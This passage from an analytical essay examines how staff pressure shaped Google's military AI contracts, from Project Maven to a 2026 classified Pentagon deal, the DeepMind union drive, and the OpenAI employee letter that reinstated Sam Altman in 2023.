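The principles also applied only to what Google itself designed or deployed. The Intercept (2019) reported that start-ups backed by Gradient Ventures, Google's AI investment fund, were doing military and police work, including analysing battlefield drone data for the Army. Google employees told the site that this seemed to get round the company's commitment.

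Still, the weapons clause gave later protesters a text to cite, which the Maven protesters had lacked. Google removed the clause in 2025.

### The withdrawn JEDI bid

The first large contract to test the principles was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing project worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. Google pulled out on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. According to ITPro Today's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018), the company said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The Tech Workers Coalition, a campaign group, attributed the withdrawal to sustained pressure from workers.

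The principles were probably not the main obstacle to bidding. Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the contract if several companies could have shared it. The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft, then cancelled it in July 2021. By that November, Google wanted part of the replacement (Carpenter 2021, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*). In December 2022 it won a share of that $9 billion contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The weapons clause was in force throughout, so Google evidently thought it could run a military cloud without breaking the clause.

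The nine engineers may have a better claim to some of the credit. Google was likely to need the air gap for the more sensitive parts of JEDI, and Amazon and Microsoft already had the necessary certificates. By refusing to build the air gap, the engineers may have made it harder for Google to bid.

### Who took over the Maven work

Maven continued after Google left. Google worked on the project until its contract ran out in March 2019, and its algorithms stayed in use after that. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work. Google also kept some ties to the project. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, a senior executive told staff that the new contractor would run some of the work on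 Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

Larger companies also took on this work. Microsoft won $30 million in subcontracts from 2019 and Amazon $20 million from 2020, both through ECS Federal. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*, the subcontracts do not name Maven, but other documents under the same deals link them to it.

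Palantir, a data analysis company, gained the most. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had hoped Google would build him a kind of Google Earth for war. When Google left, he flew out to persuade Palantir to build the interface instead. Palantir built Maven Smart System, which is now used across the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, and that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

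The protesters largely succeeded for several years if they aimed to keep Google from building warfare technology, but they did not keep AI out of targeting. The staff of one supplier probably could not have done that while other suppliers wanted the work. They may have slowed the project down, but people disagree about whether that was good. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that better AI would have prevented it, though this claim can't be tested.

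### Dragonfly

While Google was adopting its principles, some of its engineers were building Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would comply with government censorship. Most employees also learned of this project from the press, in August 2018. About 1,400 of them signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. They argued that the AI Principles were clearly not enough, since work on Dragonfly had continued after Google adopted them. When Google cited the principles in withdrawing from JEDI, critics asked why the principles did not rule out Dragonfly too (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*).

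Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who had come across Dragonfly's source code, resigned over it. As Hirschman would have expected, he continued his opposition from outside the company. In 2019 he founded Tech Inquiry, which investigates technology companies' government contracts, and he found the Microsoft and Amazon subcontracts.

Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had terminated Dragonfly. Staff were again only part of the pressure. Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called for an end to the project, and members of Congress had questioned Pichai about it. Unlike with Maven, no other company could take over and launch a censored version of Google, so the protesters stopped the product itself. But Chinese users already had other censored search engines, so the decision probably did little to change what they could read.

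### The walkout and the dismissals

The largest Google protest of 2018 was over the company's handling of sexual misconduct accusations against executives, not over AI. About 20,000 employees and contractors walked out on 1 November, and a week later Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration. The walkout drew several times as many people as the Maven letter, perhaps because it concerned their own treatment at work and because a few hours' absence carried less risk.

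Two of its organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said in April 2019 that Google had retaliated against them. Whittaker, who had also helped lead the Maven protest, said managers had told her to abandon her work on AI ethics. Stapleton said managers had told her she would be demoted. Google denied retaliating. Both women had left the company by the end of July.

In November 2019, Google dismissed four employees who had been active in workplace protests, including some against its work for the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing material outside the scope of their jobs. The four said Google was punishing them for organising. In December, Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notification reminding colleagues of their right to organise. Google said she had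 misused a security tool.

In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour law, issued a complaint against Google. It alleged that the company had unlawfully spied on and questioned employees, and had unlawfully dismissed Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland. Such a complaint is an accusation for a judge to decide. The Board issued it more than a year after Google dismissed Berland.

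## Google's withdrawal of the weapons pledge and the staff response

Google withdrew its weapons pledge in February 2025. The following year it agreed to supply AI for classified Pentagon work. Staff tried to stop the deal with petitions and appeals to executives, and a few resigned, but they won no binding limits. Google had much more to lose by refusing than in 2018, and there is little sign that anyone whose departure would have seriously hurt the company threatened to leave.

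### Dismissals over Project Nimbus

Google had already become less tolerant of staff protest. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Employee opposition grew during the war in Gaza. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, for several hours, until police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50 according to No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, while the campaign said some were bystanders.

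The weapons pledge was still in force, but the two sides disagreed about whether it covered Nimbus. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers.

A sit-in is far more disruptive than a letter, so the dismissals don't show that Google would have fired people for signing a letter. But the dismissals probably made colleagues more cautious, and they removed people who were willing to act first. In Granovetter's example of ten engineers, dismissing the one who would sign regardless of what the others do is enough to keep the other nine from signing.

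### The 2025 change to the principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it had promised not to pursue. All four items were still in its principles on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, co-wrote the announcement, *Responsible AI*. It describes a global competition for AI leadership as geopolitics grows more complex. It argues that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

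Google replaced the list with a promise that benefits would substantially outweigh risks and that it would respect international law and human rights. Google itself would now also judge whether the benefits of weapons work outweighed the risks. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, cites WIRED's assessment that the new language was vague enough to allow work on weapons and surveillance.

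*Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025) reported that several employees posted their dismay on an internal message board. But Google did not tie dropping the pledge to any particular contract, so employees had no project to refuse and no deadline to organise around. When a contract came later, they no longer had a current promise to hold Google to.

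### Turner's plan to win over a few people

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Google was negotiating over the same terms.

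Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from accepting them. His account of the campaign is the fullest, and parts of it have no other public source. He mostly withholds what people told him in private, and warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions.

Turner's search for hard-to-replace colleagues narrowed to one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Turner thought a larger group would be easier to break up, because management could offer the more senior members perhaps $15 million each to stay, and if a few accepted, the others would lose confidence. Dean also seemed to have committed himself already, since in 2018 he had signed a public pledge never to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and DeepMind had signed it too.

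By Turner's count, about 250 staff signed a petition in late February asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed basic red lines. The New York Times also reported on the petition, so Turner isn't the only source for its existence. Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner knows of no other Google executive who acted publicly.

On 17 March the two men had lunch. Turner had written a 25-page proposal, because he feared that a general demand for a better deal would only produce better-looking wording. It set two limits on what governments could do with Google's AI:

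- Systems that select and attack targets would need appropriate human control over each use of force.
- Governments could not use the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals whom they were not already investigating.

Turner proposed a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any such decision. To soften opposition, Turner gave two seats to Google's cloud business and limited any delay to ten days.

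Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who expected an answer to take months, and he never received an assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers were telling him that Google wouldn't sign. Turner is the only source for this account and for the claim that several senior employees had signalled they would back Dean if he took a stand.

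Turner infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave. He may be right, but the contract could have looked the same if Dean had threatened to leave and Google had decided to risk losing him.

### The classified deal

In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work. News of a signed deal broke at almost the same time. The deal lets the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

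The reported text states that, unless people exercise appropriate oversight and control, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters at the government's request. These terms bind Google more tightly than they bind the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation rather than a prohibition, and even a firm ban with the same qualifier would have allowed autonomous weapons under whatever oversight counted as appropriate.

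Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider defended the company's position in April, saying it was proud to support national security alongside other leading companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). She added that Google still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

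Staff would have struggled to enforce even a binding clause. They could learn about Maven because Google engineers were doing the work. Turner expects that on a classified network, Google will not see what the military asks Gemini or how it uses the answers. He is guessing about the technical arrangements, but if he is right, employees have lost the inside knowledge that made them plausible enforcers.

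### Why Google did not give way

The 2026 letter drew less than a sixth as many signatures as the Maven letter, although Google had more than twice as many employees by then. Its organisers had much less time, and with layoffs across the technology sector, some employees may also have declined to sign because they feared for their jobs. Staff were still willing to sign a petition to protect those jobs. In July, more than 4,500 asked for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

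Few people resigned over the deal. Turner left without taking a job at another lab, and knew of only one other person who had quit over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Anyone who wanted to avoid working for a Pentagon supplier also had fewer places to go, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms.

The largest change was probably in how much Google stood to lose by refusing. In 2018, it could drop Maven and still bid for other Pentagon work. By 2026, the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. In the earlier invented example, six resignations costing $100 million each were enough to protect a pledge. If the government would also impose $1 billion in losses on a lab that kept its pledge, protecting it would take 16 resignations.

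Nobody outside Google knows how much fear of the government influenced its decision. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, guessed that this fear motivated the 2025 change to the principles, but he said he had no inside information. Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab could resist government pressure, at least for a time, if its leaders were willing to accept the consequences.

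### What the pressure may have changed

The 2018 protest still affected Google's dealings with the Pentagon eight years later. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. Google researchers' signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic added to the worry that the company might back out again. Turner takes some credit for this because he had introduced Dean and several others to the brief.

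A customer's doubts harm a supplier, and they may have slowed the talks. But they did not prevent the deal, and they could even have made Google more willing to accept loose terms to prove it was dependable.

Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry was among those selected. According to records seen by Bloomberg News, Google told the government of its decision on 11 February, following an internal ethics review. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The withdrawal is the best evidence that some internal restraint survived the removal of the weapons clause, but it came before the petition to Dean, so the petition can't have caused it.

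The contest had an obvious purpose that reviewers could assess. A contract for any lawful use gives them much less to assess, because Google may never learn what the military does with the model. A company could therefore review individual projects fairly strictly and still supply AI for uses its reviewers would have rejected.

### The case against staff control

Hassabis has defended working with governments by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can assume democratic values will win out. He also maintains that the principles haven't changed, because they always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did apply that test to harm in general, but they excluded weapons regardless of the benefits.

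Hassabis also has a broader argument against fixed rules. He once tried to give DeepMind a legal structure partly independent of Google, and failed. He has since said that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who set strict limits years in advance will probably set them in the wrong places. He prefers to build trust inside the company and take part in the discussion when a safety question arises.

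Turner replies that a person involved in the decisions faces the same pressures as a board, but with less transparency and a personal stake in staying. He points out that Hassabis's involvement did not produce any binding limit in the Pentagon contract, though he allows that it may have averted something worse. Thomson faced the same uncertainty about George Ball's influence on Vietnam policy.

The protests also face a democratic objection, which would apply even if Google's leaders agreed with the protesters. Elected governments decide how to defend a country and answer to voters and courts, whereas Google's engineers answer to neither for defence policy, and many of those at DeepMind's London headquarters can't vote in American elections. If a few hundred of them could deny the Pentagon a technology, they would be making defence policy without a mandate. Staff with different politics could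 use the same power against policies that the protesters support. Armed forces also need suppliers that won't withdraw during a war.

One answer is that when a company refuses to sell something, the government can still buy it elsewhere. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven, and it had several for classified AI. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued in February that a company should be able to refuse a use of its product without being threatened with economic destruction. This answer is strongest when there are many suppliers, but that is also when a refusal achieves least. If staff at every capable lab refused together, they could override an elected government.

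Turner also doubts that elected representatives have decided the matter. Legislators wrote surveillance law before AI could profile whole populations, so "lawful" may cover practices they never considered. Under his proposal, the chief scientist and the review body could lift the company's limits once Congress passed substantial legislation on these uses. Employees can also argue that they were asking Google to keep its public promise, but that argument weakened once Google openly withdrew the promise.

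DeepMind's union organisers have asked Google to stop supplying the military altogether and to let individual engineers refuse to take part. The democratic objection is strongest against the first demand and has little force against the second.

### The union drive in London

The union drive at DeepMind began in response to Google's withdrawal of the weapons pledge in 2025, according to WIRED reporting that Bot Mutiny summarises. On 5 May 2026, staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 people at DeepMind's London office. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands: that Google stop the US military and Israel from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral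 grounds.

*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (Communication Workers Union, 2026) reported that 98% of the union's members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Google objected that there had been "no vote to unionize", because DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Both statements are accurate. The result is weak evidence of what other staff want, because people who have already joined a union will nearly always want their employer to recognise it, and the union did not give the number of votes.

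Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a window of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to compel recognition. A law that came into force in April had lowered some of the hurdles to recognition.

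John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. On 12 November the unions applied to the committee for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot. Google had recently agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, but *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes the agreement to a new legal right of access.

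Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks only for collective bargaining on pay, hours and holidays. According to Steinhorn's sympathetic account of the campaign, management argues that staff have no right to bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on.

British strike law creates a similar difficulty. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa, because the union's objection to apartheid was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that the union could have asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts, though later judges warned against using such a clause as a pretext. An individual right to refuse may therefore be both the organisers' most practical demand and the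 easiest to defend on democratic grounds.

Some DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. A strike could hurt Google, and managers would find it hard to tell from research that had gone badly. But Google might not notice a strike unless the strikers announced it, and organisers would struggle to check who was taking part.

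Sofia Liguori's resignation seems to have helped the organisers who stayed at DeepMind. Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 and worked on making electrical grids more efficient, had been active in the union drive. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She then published a DeepMind contract that barred employees for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend those contracts, and that employees think the bad publicity may have made management more cautious towards the union.

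The organisers also believe DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers. They told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before companies can claim that AI can do the researchers' jobs. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a vote was coming soon and that the union would represent 1,200 people if most voters supported it. The organisers hope more than half of those staff will vote.

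## The November 2023 OpenAI staff letter

Google's staff could not hold their company to its weapons pledge, but OpenAI's staff made their board reverse a decision in less than five days. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Nearly every employee then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman had his job back by the following Tuesday night. This was probably the most effective use of employee leverage at any AI lab so far, but the staff used it against the directors whose job was to hold OpenAI to its mission.

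Many of the details came out only through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose, which went to trial in spring 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

### The board's duty and its reasons

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money from investors such as Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the organisation. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets out its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The for-profit company's operating agreement put this mission ahead of any obligation to make money.

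David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They don't run it from day to day, but they choose the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony describes ordinary nonprofit practice. OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Altman even if investors and staff objected.

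The board's public statement gave only one reason for firing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman*. It offered no examples. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about what the board meant.

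The directors said more under oath. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports her account that the process started when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns to her. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

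Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, was more specific. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces a passage of her deposition in which a lawyer lists six incidents and she agrees that each played a part. Three concerned the safety board that reviewed new models. Altman had told the directors that this board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, had not disclosed that GPT-4 had been tested in India without its review, and had claimed that OpenAI's lawyers said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. He had also been slow to add an AI safety expert to the board of directors, had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release, and had falsely claimed that McCauley said Toner should leave.

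Altman told the jury he was honest and trustworthy. He described ChatGPT's launch as a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

The six incidents concerned internal reviews and whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. None was a breach of a public safety pledge. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, went further in a memo to staff, writing that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". But *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, which quotes the memo, reports that management learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, so Lightcap had taken no part in the decision. McCauley's testimony suggests the memo was too sweeping. Directors who can't rely on what they hear about safety reviews can't tell whether the company is keeping its promises.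 Schizer argued that no board should accept a chief executive skipping such a review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

### From the dismissal to the letter

On Thursday night the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman at noon on Friday, Pacific time. Microsoft heard 10 to 15 minutes before he did, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

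Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. But by the weekend, Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott was writing that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The board also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, said in his deposition that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

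Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply follows from the nonprofit's purpose of making AI benefit humanity, since the directors would have no duty to preserve a company that had become a danger to humanity. Many employees nevertheless found it outrageous. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were not among them.

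On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who had supported his return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft.

### What the letter demanded

The staff letter appeared on Monday morning. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces it in full. It made three demands:

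- All the current directors should resign.
- Before leaving, they should appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd".
- Altman and Brockman should return.

The threat was less definite than news reports made it sound. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had positions for everyone. In the next sentence they were firmer, saying they would take "this step imminently" unless the board complied, but they set no deadline.

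The letter was mostly about how the board had behaved. It accused the directors of incompetence and bad faith, quoted the remark about destroying the company, and complained that they had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Yet Sutskever, who signed it, had written a memo with dozens of pages of examples. He said in his deposition that he got most of its screenshots from Murati, who also signed. The complaint may still have been fair coming from everyone else, because the board had shown the staff nothing. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman before the dismissal because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear. That doesn't explain why the board stayed silent afterward. The directors may have wanted to protect the executives who had helped them, or their lawyers may have advised them to say little.

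Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that about 500 people had signed when the letter became public. The count reached 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time and 747 by the end of the day, which was 97% of the company's roughly 770 employees.

### Why the threat was credible

Altman's dismissal gave much of OpenAI's staff reason to leave if the decision stood and to stay if the board reversed it, as the bargaining model requires.

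OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from a private company's employees. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy at an $86 billion valuation. The sale was due to close in early December, and nobody had been paid yet. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees could therefore expect a large payment if he came back and perhaps nothing if he didn't.

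The amounts were large for ordinary staff as well as founders. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* cites a Business Insider report that a typical employee had a base salary of at least $300,000 and equity worth about $2 million over four years.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to set up a subsidiary for Altman's team. Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI employees' pay, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join his start-up, Inflection. For many employees, the best outcome was probably staying at OpenAI with Altman, the second best was a job elsewhere, and the worst was staying without him.

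Each signature also made the threat more believable. If OpenAI lost 500 of its 770 employees, it would be worth much less to the remaining 270, so even people who would have been happy to work under Shear had more reason to leave as others signed. Granovetter's engineers did not face this added pressure, since they were waiting only for safety in numbers.

Toner's remark suggests that at least one director might have accepted the loss of the company. Leaders who don't mind losing their staff are normally hard to threaten, but these staff were threatening to continue the same work at Microsoft, which had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and no obligation to follow its charter. Even a director who would rather see OpenAI close than abandon its mission would gain little if the same people built the same systems beyond the board's control.

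### How the board gave way

On Monday the directors were still prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. By then they had lost the support of Sutskever, who had faced growing pressure from staff over the weekend. Investors were exploring legal action, and some customers were approaching rival labs. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a mass departure, backed by Microsoft's job guarantee, ended the standoff. That is plausible, but all these pressures came within a few days, so nobody can isolate the letter's effect.

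The staff got only part of what they had asked for. Under Tuesday's agreement, Altman returned as chief executive but did not at first rejoin the board. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board with two new members, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman also accepted an investigation into the dismissal.

Microsoft also had a say in the new board. When Altman asked by text whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No", and Scott objected even more strongly to another. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, and he described their input as suggestions. Even so, OpenAI's largest investor had helped choose the board of a nonprofit whose structure was meant to resist pressure from investors.

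### The $25 billion estimate

Several accounts say that hiring OpenAI's staff would have cost Microsoft about $25 billion. GeekWire describes this as Microsoft's own calculation of what it would take to match employees' pay and unvested equity, and reports that Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition. But Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, also gave the figure in a text message to Altman and Nadella. He put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested holding, according to a report by The Information that Siegler quotes in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*.

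Siegler thinks the higher figure matches a $29 billion valuation of the whole company. This is probably a coincidence, since the tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that price, $25 billion would be about 29% of the company, a plausible share for the staff. It would average more than $32 million per employee, many times the typical $2 million package, so founders and early employees must have held much of the total. The estimate for Sutskever is harder to check. It implies that his stake was worth about $4 billion in 2023, but he testified in 2026, after OpenAI's valuation had risen roughly tenfold, that it was worth only about $7 billion. He may have sold some shares, later investment may have diluted his stake, or the 2023 figure may have been too high.

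The $25 billion was an estimate made during the crisis, not a signed offer. It covered equity but left out future salaries and any payment to OpenAI's other investors. Scott publicly promised to match everyone's pay only on Tuesday, after almost all the signatories had signed. The letter mentioned only "positions". According to Sohail's account of the Business Insider report, Microsoft's commitment was verbal, and one employee doubted that it would have paid for lost equity.

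Nadella had a strong reason to pay to hire OpenAI's employees. He said in his deposition that "the worst outcome" would have been for them to leave for Microsoft's competitors. But an outside offer puts pressure on a board as long as the board believes employees would take it, and Microsoft never had to find out what hiring them would cost.

### Bluffing and pressure to sign

Some employees later admitted that they had never wanted to go to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays more of the Business Insider report, in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. One said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake.

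These anonymous remarks from a handful of people don't show that most signatories would have stayed. According to the same account, employees were ready to leave but hoped to join other AI start-ups. If so, they were bluffing only about where they would go, and the board would still have lost them.

Others seem to have signed because it was risky not to. People signed by name, so if Altman returned he could see who had not. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher who did not sign, recalled pressure to do so. He thought the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for independent replacements. The letter did use the word "independent", but one of the two people it suggested, Taylor, had close ties to Altman.

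Thezvi also observes that many of those who did not sign left within about six months. That could mean OpenAI punished them, or that people who already disliked its direction were less likely to sign and more likely to leave. Too few people were involved to tell which explanation is right.

The staff may not have written the letter entirely on their own. Shontell wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. She did not name the firm or give a source, but the investors had as much to lose as the employees did.

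### Did the staff override the mission or defend it?

On one reading, employees who were about to become rich removed the only people who could put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. The board had dismissed a chief executive it could not trust, partly over safety reviews, and the staff brought him back without knowing what he had done. The directors who resigned were among those most concerned with safety. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

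Yet Campbell had signed the letter. She told the jury she did so only because she feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she believed his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". On this second reading, the staff were protecting the mission from a board that had made a drastic decision, refused to explain it and had no workable plan.

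Sutskever gave a similar reason. He testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He did not withdraw his criticism of Altman and still held that executives need correct information to achieve any grand goal, but he faulted the board for its haste, inexperience and reliance on poor legal advice.

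Both witnesses described their motives more than two years later. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, who by then had left OpenAI because she thought it was abandoning its commitment to safety. Both facts may have affected how she remembered supporting Altman. Sutskever had billions of dollars at stake, though he said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity. But their accounts make sense, and they show how someone could agree with much of the board's case and still sign.

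Suppose a safety researcher gives 10 points to an intact OpenAI without Altman, 6 to OpenAI with him back, and 2 to everyone moving to Microsoft. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the company survives without Altman, backing the board has an expected value of 7.6 points. That is more than the 6 points for his return, so she should not support the letter. At 30%, the expected value falls to 4.4, and she should support it. The break-even chance is 50%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who saw 500 names on the letter on Monday morning had good reason to think the chance was well below 50%.

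The danger that Campbell feared came largely from her colleagues' threat to leave, which depended on Microsoft's offer. Some employees may have made the threat because they wanted their money, others may have signed because they believed the first group would go, and some may have had both motives. Together, the employees who signed restored a chief executive whom the board had found untrustworthy, before the staff could judge the evidence.

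The board could probably have made a staff revolt less likely by publishing something like McCauley's six examples on Friday. Safety-minded employees would then have had a reason to support the board, and the letter's signers could not have complained that there was no evidence. But the staff with the most to gain from the tender offer might have revolted anyway.

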